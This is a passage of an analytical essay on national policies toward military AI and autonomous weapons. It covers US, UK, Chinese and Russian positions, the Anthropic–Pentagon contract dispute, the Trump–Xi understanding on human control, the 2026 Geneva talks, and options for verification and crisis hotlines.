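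A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the danger to American troops and allies if a hurried revision cut testing or limited commanders' judgement, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce that danger (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, since no commander wants a weapon that fails (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

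The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new directive since then, but it did not announce the April doctrine either, so the lack of a public text is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Sources also disagree about how much had already changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) contends that Hegseth's January AI strategy apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement. This probably overstates the change, because in June both the Pentagon and the reporters who had seen the new doctrine still treated the 2023 directive as current policy. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. That was wrong, because the directive also covers weapons that need no operator once activated.

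On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply the whole military with robotic and autonomous systems. He argued that war is changing faster than the process that supports it and that the United States needs "both quality and quantity" (Reuters, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times). The command does not exist yet. Its planners intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and start limited operations by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

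Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces in large numbers. Nothing in that mission changes who approves an attack, and many of the machines could have human pilots. The pressure would come later, because a force with 50,000 drones and 5,000 pilots can use most of them at once only if one person supervises ten. (Those numbers are invented.)

### Britain's move away from approval

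British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the fuller wording, which describes this involvement as the way to achieve "meaningful human control". The Ministry of Defence applies the phrase to weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*.

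The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" has a narrower meaning in Britain than in the United States. If a British officer sets the limits of the tank drone's search, that may count as human involvement appropriate to the context. The drone would then not be "fully" autonomous, though it would still be an autonomous weapon under the American definition. In 2017, British doctrine defined autonomy even more narrowly, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon of the time could do.

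In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said openly that there might be circumstances in which machines should decide on strikes themselves, which the phrase already allowed. He said Britain needed to be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary. *Роботи с морал?*, a Bulgarian news report from Vesti.bg, carries his remarks, citing The Guardian, alongside an interview with David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In 2014 Omand chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell fighters from civilians or judge proportionality. He now thinks that generative AI can weigh those questions, and that people will inevitably supervise such weapons without authorising each attack.

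Omand's change of mind deserves some weight, since he is revising his own published view and the technology has improved enormously since 2014. But he is describing what software can evaluate, and it may still lack the facts it needs, as with the drone that arrives two minutes before it must assess a truck beside a clinic.

In January the UK Ministry of Defence gave 26 companies a four-year contract for the "Decide" part of Asgard, a programme meant to help the army find and strike targets faster and at longer range. The ministry is also planning a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons. Its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) says that sharing information will let Britain act faster than its adversaries.

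Two descriptions of British targeting plans are hard to reconcile. Parliament's research office, POST, describes a hypothetical attack in which drones slip past a warship and head for an island base. Data on the threat goes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm it. On 13 November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on slides about British targeting that carried the slogan "autonomous by default, human by exception".

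A slogan on a slide is not policy, and how much people review would depend largely on who picks the exceptions. If a commander decides beforehand that people will review every target near houses, they could end up reviewing most targets in a war. If the software refers only the cases it rates as uncertain, people might see 20 targets out of 1,000, and those might not be the ones that most need review. The targeting database listed the school at Minab as a military site with no sign of doubt, so software that relied on the entry would have had no basis for referring it to anyone.

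### Bans that would exclude very little

China has called for a ban on using autonomous weapons, which makes it appear the most restrictive of the major powers, but its definition of these weapons greatly narrows the ban. In papers for the CCW in 2018 and 2022, China listed five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal; no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills regardless of conditions and targets; and it evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond what people expected.

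If a weapon must have all five, almost nothing qualifies. The tank drone is lethal and nobody can stop it, but it attacks only tanks and doesn't learn. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off. But it was reportedly looking for propane tanks, and Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes it from weapons that adapt to battlefield data. An ordinary landmine comes closest, because it is lethal, acts without human control, can't be recalled and kills whoever steps on it, and lacks only the ability to learn.

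A manufacturer could also escape the ban by adding an off switch. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal because it cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, so the ban would mostly repeat existing law.

Requiring only one of the five features would be absurd, since lethality alone would cover every artillery shell. A workable ban could require three, for example that a weapon is lethal, acts without human control and cannot be stopped. That ban would cover the tank drone. Whether a ban requires three features or all five therefore matters more than China's declared support for one. The word "use" also matters more than that support, because Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded that China wanted to prohibit only the use of such weapons, which would leave it free to develop and stockpile them.

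By contrast, China's white paper of November 2025 demands that "all relevant weapons systems" remain under human control. Beijing has not explained which systems are relevant.

France renounces fully autonomous weapons but allows partially autonomous ones. In 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules, particularly about which targets to engage, and act without any human command assessing the situation. Commanders may let a partially autonomous weapon identify and engage targets for a limited time and within a set framework. The tank drone is permitted under this policy, as is nearly everything else that armies have asked for.

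The French line does have some value for the future. An army that updated its drones' targeting software from combat data every night, without anyone checking the result, might cross it. Compliance would also be easier to check than with China's line, because investigators would only need to establish whether people had approved the rules the drone was following.

According to the Arms Control Association, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint in its comment on a 2024 UN resolution and held that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into international agreements because, it said, international law does not define them clearly.

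Russia is right that terms such as "meaningful control" are vague. Britain and the United States both use "appropriate", which is too loose a standard to breach by accident. But law often starts with vague words, and "excessive" civilian harm has no numerical definition either. States could define meaningful control in a treaty, for example by limiting the area and duration of a weapon's use. By rejecting the term before anyone has defined it, Russia is left with a constraint that it alone interprets, while its forces use drones like the V2U that have no link to an operator.

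### States that rely on existing law, and states that want more

Israel makes the Harpy and opposes a new treaty. It has argued at the Geneva talks that people apply judgement at many stages, including design, testing, legal review and the decision to deploy. This reasonably describes how weapons come into service, but it would mean a machine could kill without anyone exercising judgement at the time of the attack. Israel defended Lavender by saying that a human operator must approve any lethal action, but its position in Geneva does not commit it to that practice.

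India considers a treaty premature, and in 2023 it voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that 152 states supported. In 2024, its armed forces published a framework for trustworthy AI that covers qualities such as reliability, safety and transparency, which do not by themselves rule out a weapon that chooses its own targets.

Ukraine has had less time to settle definitions. Russian jamming cuts its operators' links to their drones every day, and Semafor reports that the drones can increasingly choose their own targets when that happens. Ukraine is now influencing other countries' forces. On 24 August the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military systems on battlefield data at Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). Practices from a war for survival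 may thus spread to countries at peace, which could be more careful.

The states at the other end want new law. Human Rights Watch counted 40 of them in 2021, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines, South Africa and Spain. China is also on the list, which shows that these states do not all want the same thing. The ICRC's proposal, which many supporters of a treaty draw on, would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and strictly regulate the rest. Such a treaty could allow the tank drone if its users kept the search short and away from civilians. But with no radio link, the drone might not meet the requirement that a person be able to step in.

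According to the same account, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to prevent negotiations that year. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, but few other states were interested.

### Who decides within a state

Several groups of people make American policy, and they can contradict one another. The president sets the direction, a deputy secretary signs the directive, the Joint Staff writes the targeting doctrine, and three officials review each weapon. Commanders then decide how to use the weapons. Any of these people can loosen the policy in practice, and outsiders will probably notice only if someone publishes a document.

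In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Officials can neglect these principles without breaking a rule, because they come from a memo. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all of them, and some were at an early stage. But only three of the ten staff posts responsible for spreading the principles were filled, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

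Congress could turn policy into law, which a president cannot rewrite in 90 days. The Senate's draft of this year's defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. The planning clause would go further than the directive because it would cover decision-support software such as Maven. But the senators took the phrase about human judgment from the Pentagon, and neither has defined it, so an officer who glances at a list for 20 seconds could claim to have met the standard. Horowitz doubts that revising the directive is dangerous, but he told NOTUS that Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law.

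The same bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, similar to Hegseth's but with narrower powers to buy equipment. National Law Review explains that the president can set up a combatant command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. According to the planners' memo, which Vincent obtained, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does nothing.

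### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a private company that supplied its Claude models for the Pentagon's classified networks, tried to have its contract rule out their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

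The Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Hegseth then insisted that Anthropic allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 27 February Hegseth directed officials to label the company a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI. The label is meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to the Associated Press in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*.

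The Pentagon has a serious argument that suppliers should not have the authority to set the limits. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. If suppliers set the limits, American policy on killing would depend on which firm won a contract. Commanders also have a practical objection to a tool that its maker can switch off during a battle.

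Anthropic's case rests on its knowledge of its model and its freedom to choose its customers. A developer sees how its model fails before the user does, and engineers owe it to the public to warn when a product is unfit for a purpose. Declining to sell a product for one purpose also doesn't seize control of policy, because the government can buy elsewhere, as it did.

These positions are closer than they seem. A contract could exclude some uses from the start and bar the company from interfering with the rest. That would address the commander's worry about a tool that stops working, but not Hegseth's claim that the government alone has the right to choose the uses.

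The phrase "any lawful use" also provides less protection than it seems to, because no law or directive forbids the United States from fielding an autonomous weapon that has passed its reviews. The Pentagon could therefore approve what Anthropic had refused. Unless the contract separately fixed the limits on OpenAI's models, those limits would loosen whenever the Pentagon loosened its own rules.

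Anthropic's limit was also narrow because it applied only to weapons that act with no human involved. Claude reportedly helped to organise the 1,000 attacks on the first day of the war against Iran. When an officer approves the software's targets too quickly to check them, a human still makes the final decision, so that kind of delegation could continue under the company's terms.

By June the administration had made its position in the dispute general policy. Trump's memorandum ordered that no company be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The lawsuits are about retaliation, so even if Anthropic wins both, the government could still refuse to buy a model with the company's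 conditions attached.

### Why the policies differ

The usual explanations for differences in national policy are threat, industry, law and military culture, and each can be checked against the list of states. Public opinion is similar across countries, so it cannot explain much of the difference.

Threats explain changes in a state's policy over time better than they explain differences between states. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although their laws and military traditions had hardly changed. British ministers began to talk about removing the human from the decision four years into the same war. Pakistan, however, is one of the 40 states that asked for new law on autonomous weapons, even though it faces a larger and richer rival with which it has fought several wars.

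Industrial interests help explain Pakistan's position. A state that expects to fall behind in a technology gains from a treaty that holds its rival back, while a state that expects to lead loses. This fits Human Rights Watch's observation that the states blocking negotiations were investing heavily in military AI. China's position also fits, because its definition of autonomous weapons would barely restrict its industry. Spain is an exception, as a large arms exporter that still called for a treaty.

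The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to all these states, but governments have drawn opposite conclusions from them, so law only partly explains their policies. Staying out of the mine ban treaty is not a reliable sign that a state distrusts arms control by treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all stayed out, but so has Pakistan, which has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

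Military cultures differ in how much they trust junior officers or machines, but those habits take decades to form, and British policy shifted within months. Officers can also be more careful than the politicians above them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference this year that troops "have to be very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force.

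Dependence on an ally may matter more than culture. Only two of NATO's 30 members at the time, Croatia and Spain, were among the 40 states in 2021. Members plan to fight beside American forces, often with American software, and a country with much stricter rules could be unable to use a shared system. Britain signed an AI and autonomy partnership with Washington in September 2026 to help their forces work together. Cole and Wilkinson report that some in Westminster fear an American "kill switch" in the technology they buy, a concern about suppliers similar to the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic.

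These explanations overlap too much for evidence from 40 states and a few policy changes to separate them fully. The most useful evidence would be a state that gained a strong industry and still wanted a ban. For example, if Pakistan built a large autonomous force of its own and kept asking for a treaty, self-interest would explain less than it seems to now.

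## What major powers would need to settle before a crisis

Governments set their limits on military AI separately and publish little about them, so in a crisis each would have to guess what its rivals' machines are allowed to do. In *The Age of AI* (2021), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher argued that rivals should discuss these limits beforehand. Gizmodo quotes their call for talks on the strategic, doctrinal and moral implications. Gardels's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* quotes their reason: "If a crisis comes, it will be too late to begin discussing these issues."

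Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, then urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to begin with a private conversation. The argument in the two works has roughly five premises:

1. A government cannot tell from outside how a rival's automated forces will behave.
2. A wrong guess could start or widen a war that neither side wants.
3. A crisis between automated forces may leave no time to ask.
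4. Both sides would rather reduce this danger than keep all the advantages of secrecy.
5. Limits become harder to agree once each side's forces depend on AI.

So rivals should compare their rules and settle some limits in advance.

Kissinger and his co-authors point out that strategists have always assumed a human opponent. An AI flying an aircraft may not respond to the usual signals and feints, and even its owners may not know exactly what it will do. Talks can't fully solve that problem, since a government can't explain behaviour it can't predict. Governments can still tell each other what they have authorised, such as where a weapon may go, what it may attack and who can stop it.

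The history that Kissinger and Allison recount suggests that rivals may agree only after a crisis has frightened them. In 1946, three years before the Soviet Union had a bomb, the United States proposed giving all atomic weapons to an international authority, and the Soviet representative rejected the plan. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests both date from 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had 13 days to bargain over Cuba, and governments would have no time to bargain if two swarms were exchanging fire every two seconds.

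Kissinger once doubted the fourth premise. "With AI, the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons," he said at an event covered in MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). *The Age of AI* proposes only that each side know "in general terms" what the other is doing. A state can tell a rival that no machine may launch its nuclear weapons without revealing how well its drones fly.

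Judging by the fifth premise, governments may have already missed part of their chance to agree on limits. Kissinger and Allison wanted limits before states built AI into their security structures, but by March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command was calling AI integral to the command's mission. They also counted only two AI superpowers, the United States and China, but Russia already uses drones that choose their own targets. A ban on owning a weapon is easier to agree on before anyone depends on it, but states can still set rules for operating it later, as they did for warships.

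### Which decisions stay with people, and what counts as an attack

Nuclear launch is the obvious first entry on a list of decisions that no one may automate, since seven nuclear-armed states have already promised some form of human control. *The Age of AI* proposes a wider rule, that no AI acting faster than people should take irreversible steps with strategic consequences, but accepts that defences will have to be automatic.

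Cyberattacks on nuclear warning systems would be harder to rule out by agreement. A program that searches a rival's networks for weaknesses could break into an early-warning computer that no one had chosen as a target, and the rival might mistake the intrusion for the start of a first strike. The two governments could agree to keep such programs out of each other's nuclear networks. But then each would have to reveal which networks those are, and some of them also serve conventional forces.

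A list of what each side does automate would also help. If a navy announces that its ships' guns fire automatically at any fast-moving object within two kilometres, a rival that loses a drone this way knows that no admiral ordered the shot.

Autonomous weapons make it much harder to tell an accident from an attack. Suppose a Chinese unmanned boat fires on an American patrol ship and kills 12 sailors. Someone in Beijing may have ordered it, the boat may have followed its rules in a situation nobody foresaw, or its software may have failed. The patrol ship's crew couldn't tell which had happened, and Beijing would have reason to call it an accident in every case.

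If a Chinese autonomous boat attacked by mistake, Beijing's explanation would be more believable if it did something a deliberate attacker would avoid, such as recalling every boat of that type within an hour and handing over the boat's records. The recall would also prevent a repeat, since the other boats run the same software. But it would leave a stretch of coast exposed, so Beijing would want to know beforehand that Washington would hold its ships back. An ordinary inquiry would be too slow to help in a crisis. The British report on the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in March 2003 came out in 2004.

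### What "human control" means, and when a force goes automatic

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that each country has its own understanding of "human control". One may mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop. Suppose two governments promise human control of their armed drones, but the first requires an officer to approve each attack, while the second has an officer watching a screen with a stop button. If the first government assumes that the second's drones will also wait for approval, it may send a reconnaissance aircraft past them and lose it.

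Each side would need to tell the other which person oversees a weapon, what that person sees, whether the weapon waits for their answer, and what it does if it loses contact. The last point may matter most at the start of a crisis, when a navy might be tempted to jam a rival's drones rather than shoot at them. If those drones start choosing their own targets when the link fails, as some Ukrainian drones increasingly can, the jamming would cause the attack the navy wanted to prevent.

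Governments have a motive to be vague about what their drones do when they lose contact with their operators, because a state that admits its drones turn back when jammed tells its enemy how to defeat them. Rivals could still agree that drones on peacetime patrol near the other side's forces will turn back if they lose contact, and leave each other free to change the setting in wartime.

They would also need to know when a whole force switches its weapons to automatic. A captain may set one ship's gun to automatic because missiles are coming, but a fleet could do the same as a precaution when tension rises. If the fleet announces the change, the rival knows to keep away, but it could also read the announcement as a threat or a sign of imminent attack.

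*The Age of AI* recommends agreed methods of "maximizing decision time" during periods of tension. Some require no agreement about AI. For example, if a rival promises not to harass the radar aircraft that warn ships of missiles, the other side's officers can more easily stay in charge of their weapons, which makes the rival safer too.

### Who answers for deaths, and whether limits depend on the rival

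The sailors' families and the American public would want someone held responsible for the 12 deaths. If Beijing could avoid responsibility by blaming the software, it could attack with an automated weapon and claim the attack was a malfunction. Rivals could close this loophole by agreeing that a state is responsible for everything its weapons do, including any malfunction, whatever the cause, and that it will pay compensation and name the officer who sent the weapon out.

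Human responsibility for the use of force may be the easiest item to agree on. Russia already accepts that it lies with the human decision-maker. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Schmidt, accepted this too in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021). But the Commission denied that accountability requires a person to oversee every step of an attack, and the ICRC wants much tighter limits than the Commission did. The powers could therefore agree that someone must be accountable for every death but still disagree about whether a person must make each decision to kill.

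When a rival drops its limits, whether a state may do the same depends on what the limits are for. Rules that protect civilians still apply when the enemy breaks them, because the civilians have done nothing to lose their protection. But a promise between two navies to keep unmanned boats away from each other's warships exists for their mutual benefit, and neither could reasonably keep it for long if the other stopped.

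If Russia let a machine launch its nuclear missiles, the United States would face a greater risk of accidental war, and automating its own launches would increase that risk further. A government that understood this would keep its limit on automated launch whatever its rival did, unless it feared losing its leaders and had no other way to ensure retaliation.

If a state will keep a limit only as long as its rival does, it needs a standard of proof for deciding that the rival has broken it. Otherwise a general who wants to drop the limit only has to claim that the other side already has. The two sides could require a formal complaint and a meeting before either drops the limit, which would give a wrongly accused state a chance to reply, though neither would wait for a meeting once shooting had started.

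### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports three versions of the understanding from that interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

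China's account was different again. According to Rediff (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". In that wording, Xi doesn't mention military decisions.

Here is what each version would forbid, if someone applied it literally:

| Would it forbid this? | Humans in "any military decisions" | No autonomy for "major military actions" | No "major military operation" without a human | AI "under human control" |
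|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun in automatic mode | Yes, unless switching it on counts as involvement | No | No | No, if the crew can switch it off |
| One tank-hunting drone with no radio link | Yes, unless choosing its search area counts | No | No | Probably |
| 1,000 targets that software proposes and officers approve in seconds | No | No | No | No |
| A swarm that counter-attacks by itself | Yes, unless deploying it counts | Only if the clash is "major" | No, if a person launched the patrol | Only if nobody can stop it |
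| Nuclear launch by a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless switching the system on counts | Yes |

The strictest version would outlaw weapons that both countries have or want, unless "involved" means very little. The third version covers only the start of an operation, so once a president had ordered a war, machines could make every later decision. None of the four would affect rushed approvals like those critics allege in Gaza.

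This section examines a television interview as if it were a treaty because there is no better text of the agreement. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks.

American conduct suggests one of the narrower readings. The Pentagon's rules permit autonomous weapons. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments at a drafting session in Geneva earlier in the autumn and removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike.

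On that reading, the understanding settles part of one agenda item, the list of decisions that stay with people. It goes beyond the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It doesn't cover accidents, lost links, the switch to automatic mode or who is responsible for deaths.

The two governments could take these up through the regular dialogue on AI and the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced after an earlier summit in September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Officials from each side could begin by filling in a table like the one above and comparing answers. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding, and in the same interview he defended tighter limits on selling chips to China. That gives the fourth premise some support, since the two countries agreed on something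 while remaining rivals.

### The Geneva conference

The talks in Shenzhen took place in the same week as a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which members review every five years. From 16 to 21 November, the 128 member states argued over whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, a decision that required all of them to agree.

In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations, up from 156 for the previous year's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine that abstained (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*).

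Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument. A draft from late in the week suggested a framework protocol as a compromise. It would mainly write down how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and rules could be added later (Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*).

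Russia resisted most. On the first day it blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups, which pushed much of the week's work behind closed doors. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, responded to such accounts by saying that "nobody's innocent" and suggesting that other countries were behind Russia.

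Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, though diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a way to agree. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays that report, adds that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding deal, while China and Iran were open to a new protocol. China's openness may not mean much if it keeps its five-part definition of autonomous weapons.

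Reports conflict on whether France and Germany supported a binding law. The Guardian listed them among the states that opposed one, but NPR had listed them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. They may have changed position during the week, or the reporters may have been referring to different proposals.

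The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus by 2028, but didn't commit members to making it binding. The expert group drafting it can recommend a legal form, including a binding protocol, Anews reports. The group's previous mandate, reproduced in UNODA (2025), was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". Members have therefore moved from listing elements to writing a text, which any of them can still block in the next two years.

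Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months. Some observers want states to negotiate outside the convention (Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*), as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty made that way could be strict, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. It might discourage companies and smaller armies from adopting the weapons, but it would do little about a clash between American and Chinese forces.

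The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, avoid the problem of consensus because their endorsements are non-binding. Su and colleagues recommend the summits as a place for nuclear-armed and other states to align their principles. They are a reasonable place to work on shared definitions, because delegations can accept a definition there without giving up any weapons.

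### Why outsiders cannot see a human decision

Nuclear arms inspectors count and measure physical objects. To confirm that humans control a weapon, an inspector would have to establish that it cannot attack without approval, that it has not done so, and that whoever approved its attacks used their own judgement.

Verifying that a weapon requires human approval is difficult because approval may be a software setting, which a technician could change after the inspectors left. The National Security Commission said that inspectors would have to see a weapon's code at short notice, which states would probably refuse.

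Records of past attacks can help show whether weapons attacked without approval. The Commission suggested that weapons produce records that other states can authenticate, and that inspectors spot-check these records when they suspect a violation. Altmann and Sauer's "glass box" is a similar idea. Suppose a state has 1,000 armed drones and has let 50 of them attack without approval. If nobody has tampered with the records, inspectors who check those of 60 drones chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

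If a state plans to switch its drones to automatic mode only on the first day of a war, inspectors would find no violations before then, whether they checked 60 drones or all 1,000.

Records also can't establish whether an officer considered a target carefully before approving it. A log would show that she pressed "approve" at 14:03:20. It might show that she had approved another target 20 seconds earlier, which would be a strong hint of carelessness, but a careful officer and a careless one can take the same time over an easy case.

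Some limits are easier to check because they don't concern software. Two navies could agree to keep armed unmanned boats at least 20 kilometres from each other's warships, and radar would show any breach. They could also require every armed drone to carry a receiver for a recall signal. Investigators could check for one in the wreckage, just as they could tell that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. A drone without a receiver would clearly break the rule, though having one wouldn't prove that anyone was supervising the drone.

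### Hotlines, notifications and rules of the road

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) examines what makes military AI hard to control and proposes steps that could make later agreements more likely. Several such steps have Cold War precedents.

The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link, set up after official messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban crisis. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft in the area were going to the ship's aid. Soviet officers could see the aircraft but needed the message to know their purpose.

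If an unmanned boat fires on a ship, an AI incident channel could influence what governments do in the next few hours, provided the people at each end can find out what happened and order a recall. It can't stop an exchange that lasts 20 seconds, and it works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The channel would be harder to ignore in a crisis if officers used it every week to discuss exercises or minor faults.

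By the early 1970s, American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other, would signal their manoeuvres, and would give notice of dangerous exercises. Their naval officers met every year to go over incidents. The agreement governed how ships behaved, and didn't limit their number or require inspections.

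The National Security Commission proposed a similar agreement on autonomous systems for the United States, Russia and China. Such an agreement might require unmanned boats to identify themselves, keep their distance and stay out of announced exercise areas. The 1972 rules are a weaker model where they relied on a captain's common sense. Engineers would have to turn "do not simulate an attack" into instructions a boat's software could follow, and the other side's software would have to detect that the boat was following them.

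The Commission also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a clash from escalating in certain situations until a person steps in. If both forces in the earlier example of runaway escalation stopped after three exchanges, the fire would reach only about three times its initial level, compared with 38 times after ten exchanges. Each side would still risk being shot at while it waited, so both could let their weapons keep intercepting incoming missiles until a person orders them to shoot back.

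A state can benefit from making its rival's weapons safer. In the 1970s, the Commission recalled, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The Commission was unsure whether AI has an equivalent safeguard that would prevent unauthorised escalation without also making the weapon much more effective in combat.

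### Whether a pledge is worth anything if nobody can check it

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that agreements like these would harm the United States. American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, they write, while China's Communist Party would make sure China ignored it. Outsiders couldn't detect the cheating, because the same AI model can write a legal brief and plan a cyberattack with no visible change. They also argue that the side that complied would stop learning about the weapons it had given up while its rival continued to learn. They would rather the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them.

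History gives them some support. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make such weapons. Their example of Germany after the First World War is less apt because, as they acknowledge, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing to enforce it. Inspections don't guarantee that a treaty will last, either. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* lists the American withdrawal from one nuclear treaty with Russia in 2019 and Russia's suspension of another in 2023.

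The best reply comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify one and Russia and China would probably not honour it. Yet it recommended that the United States, Russia and China all pledge that only humans will authorise the use of nuclear weapons, although nobody could verify that either. A state that believes its rivals are not building risky launch systems has less reason to build one itself.

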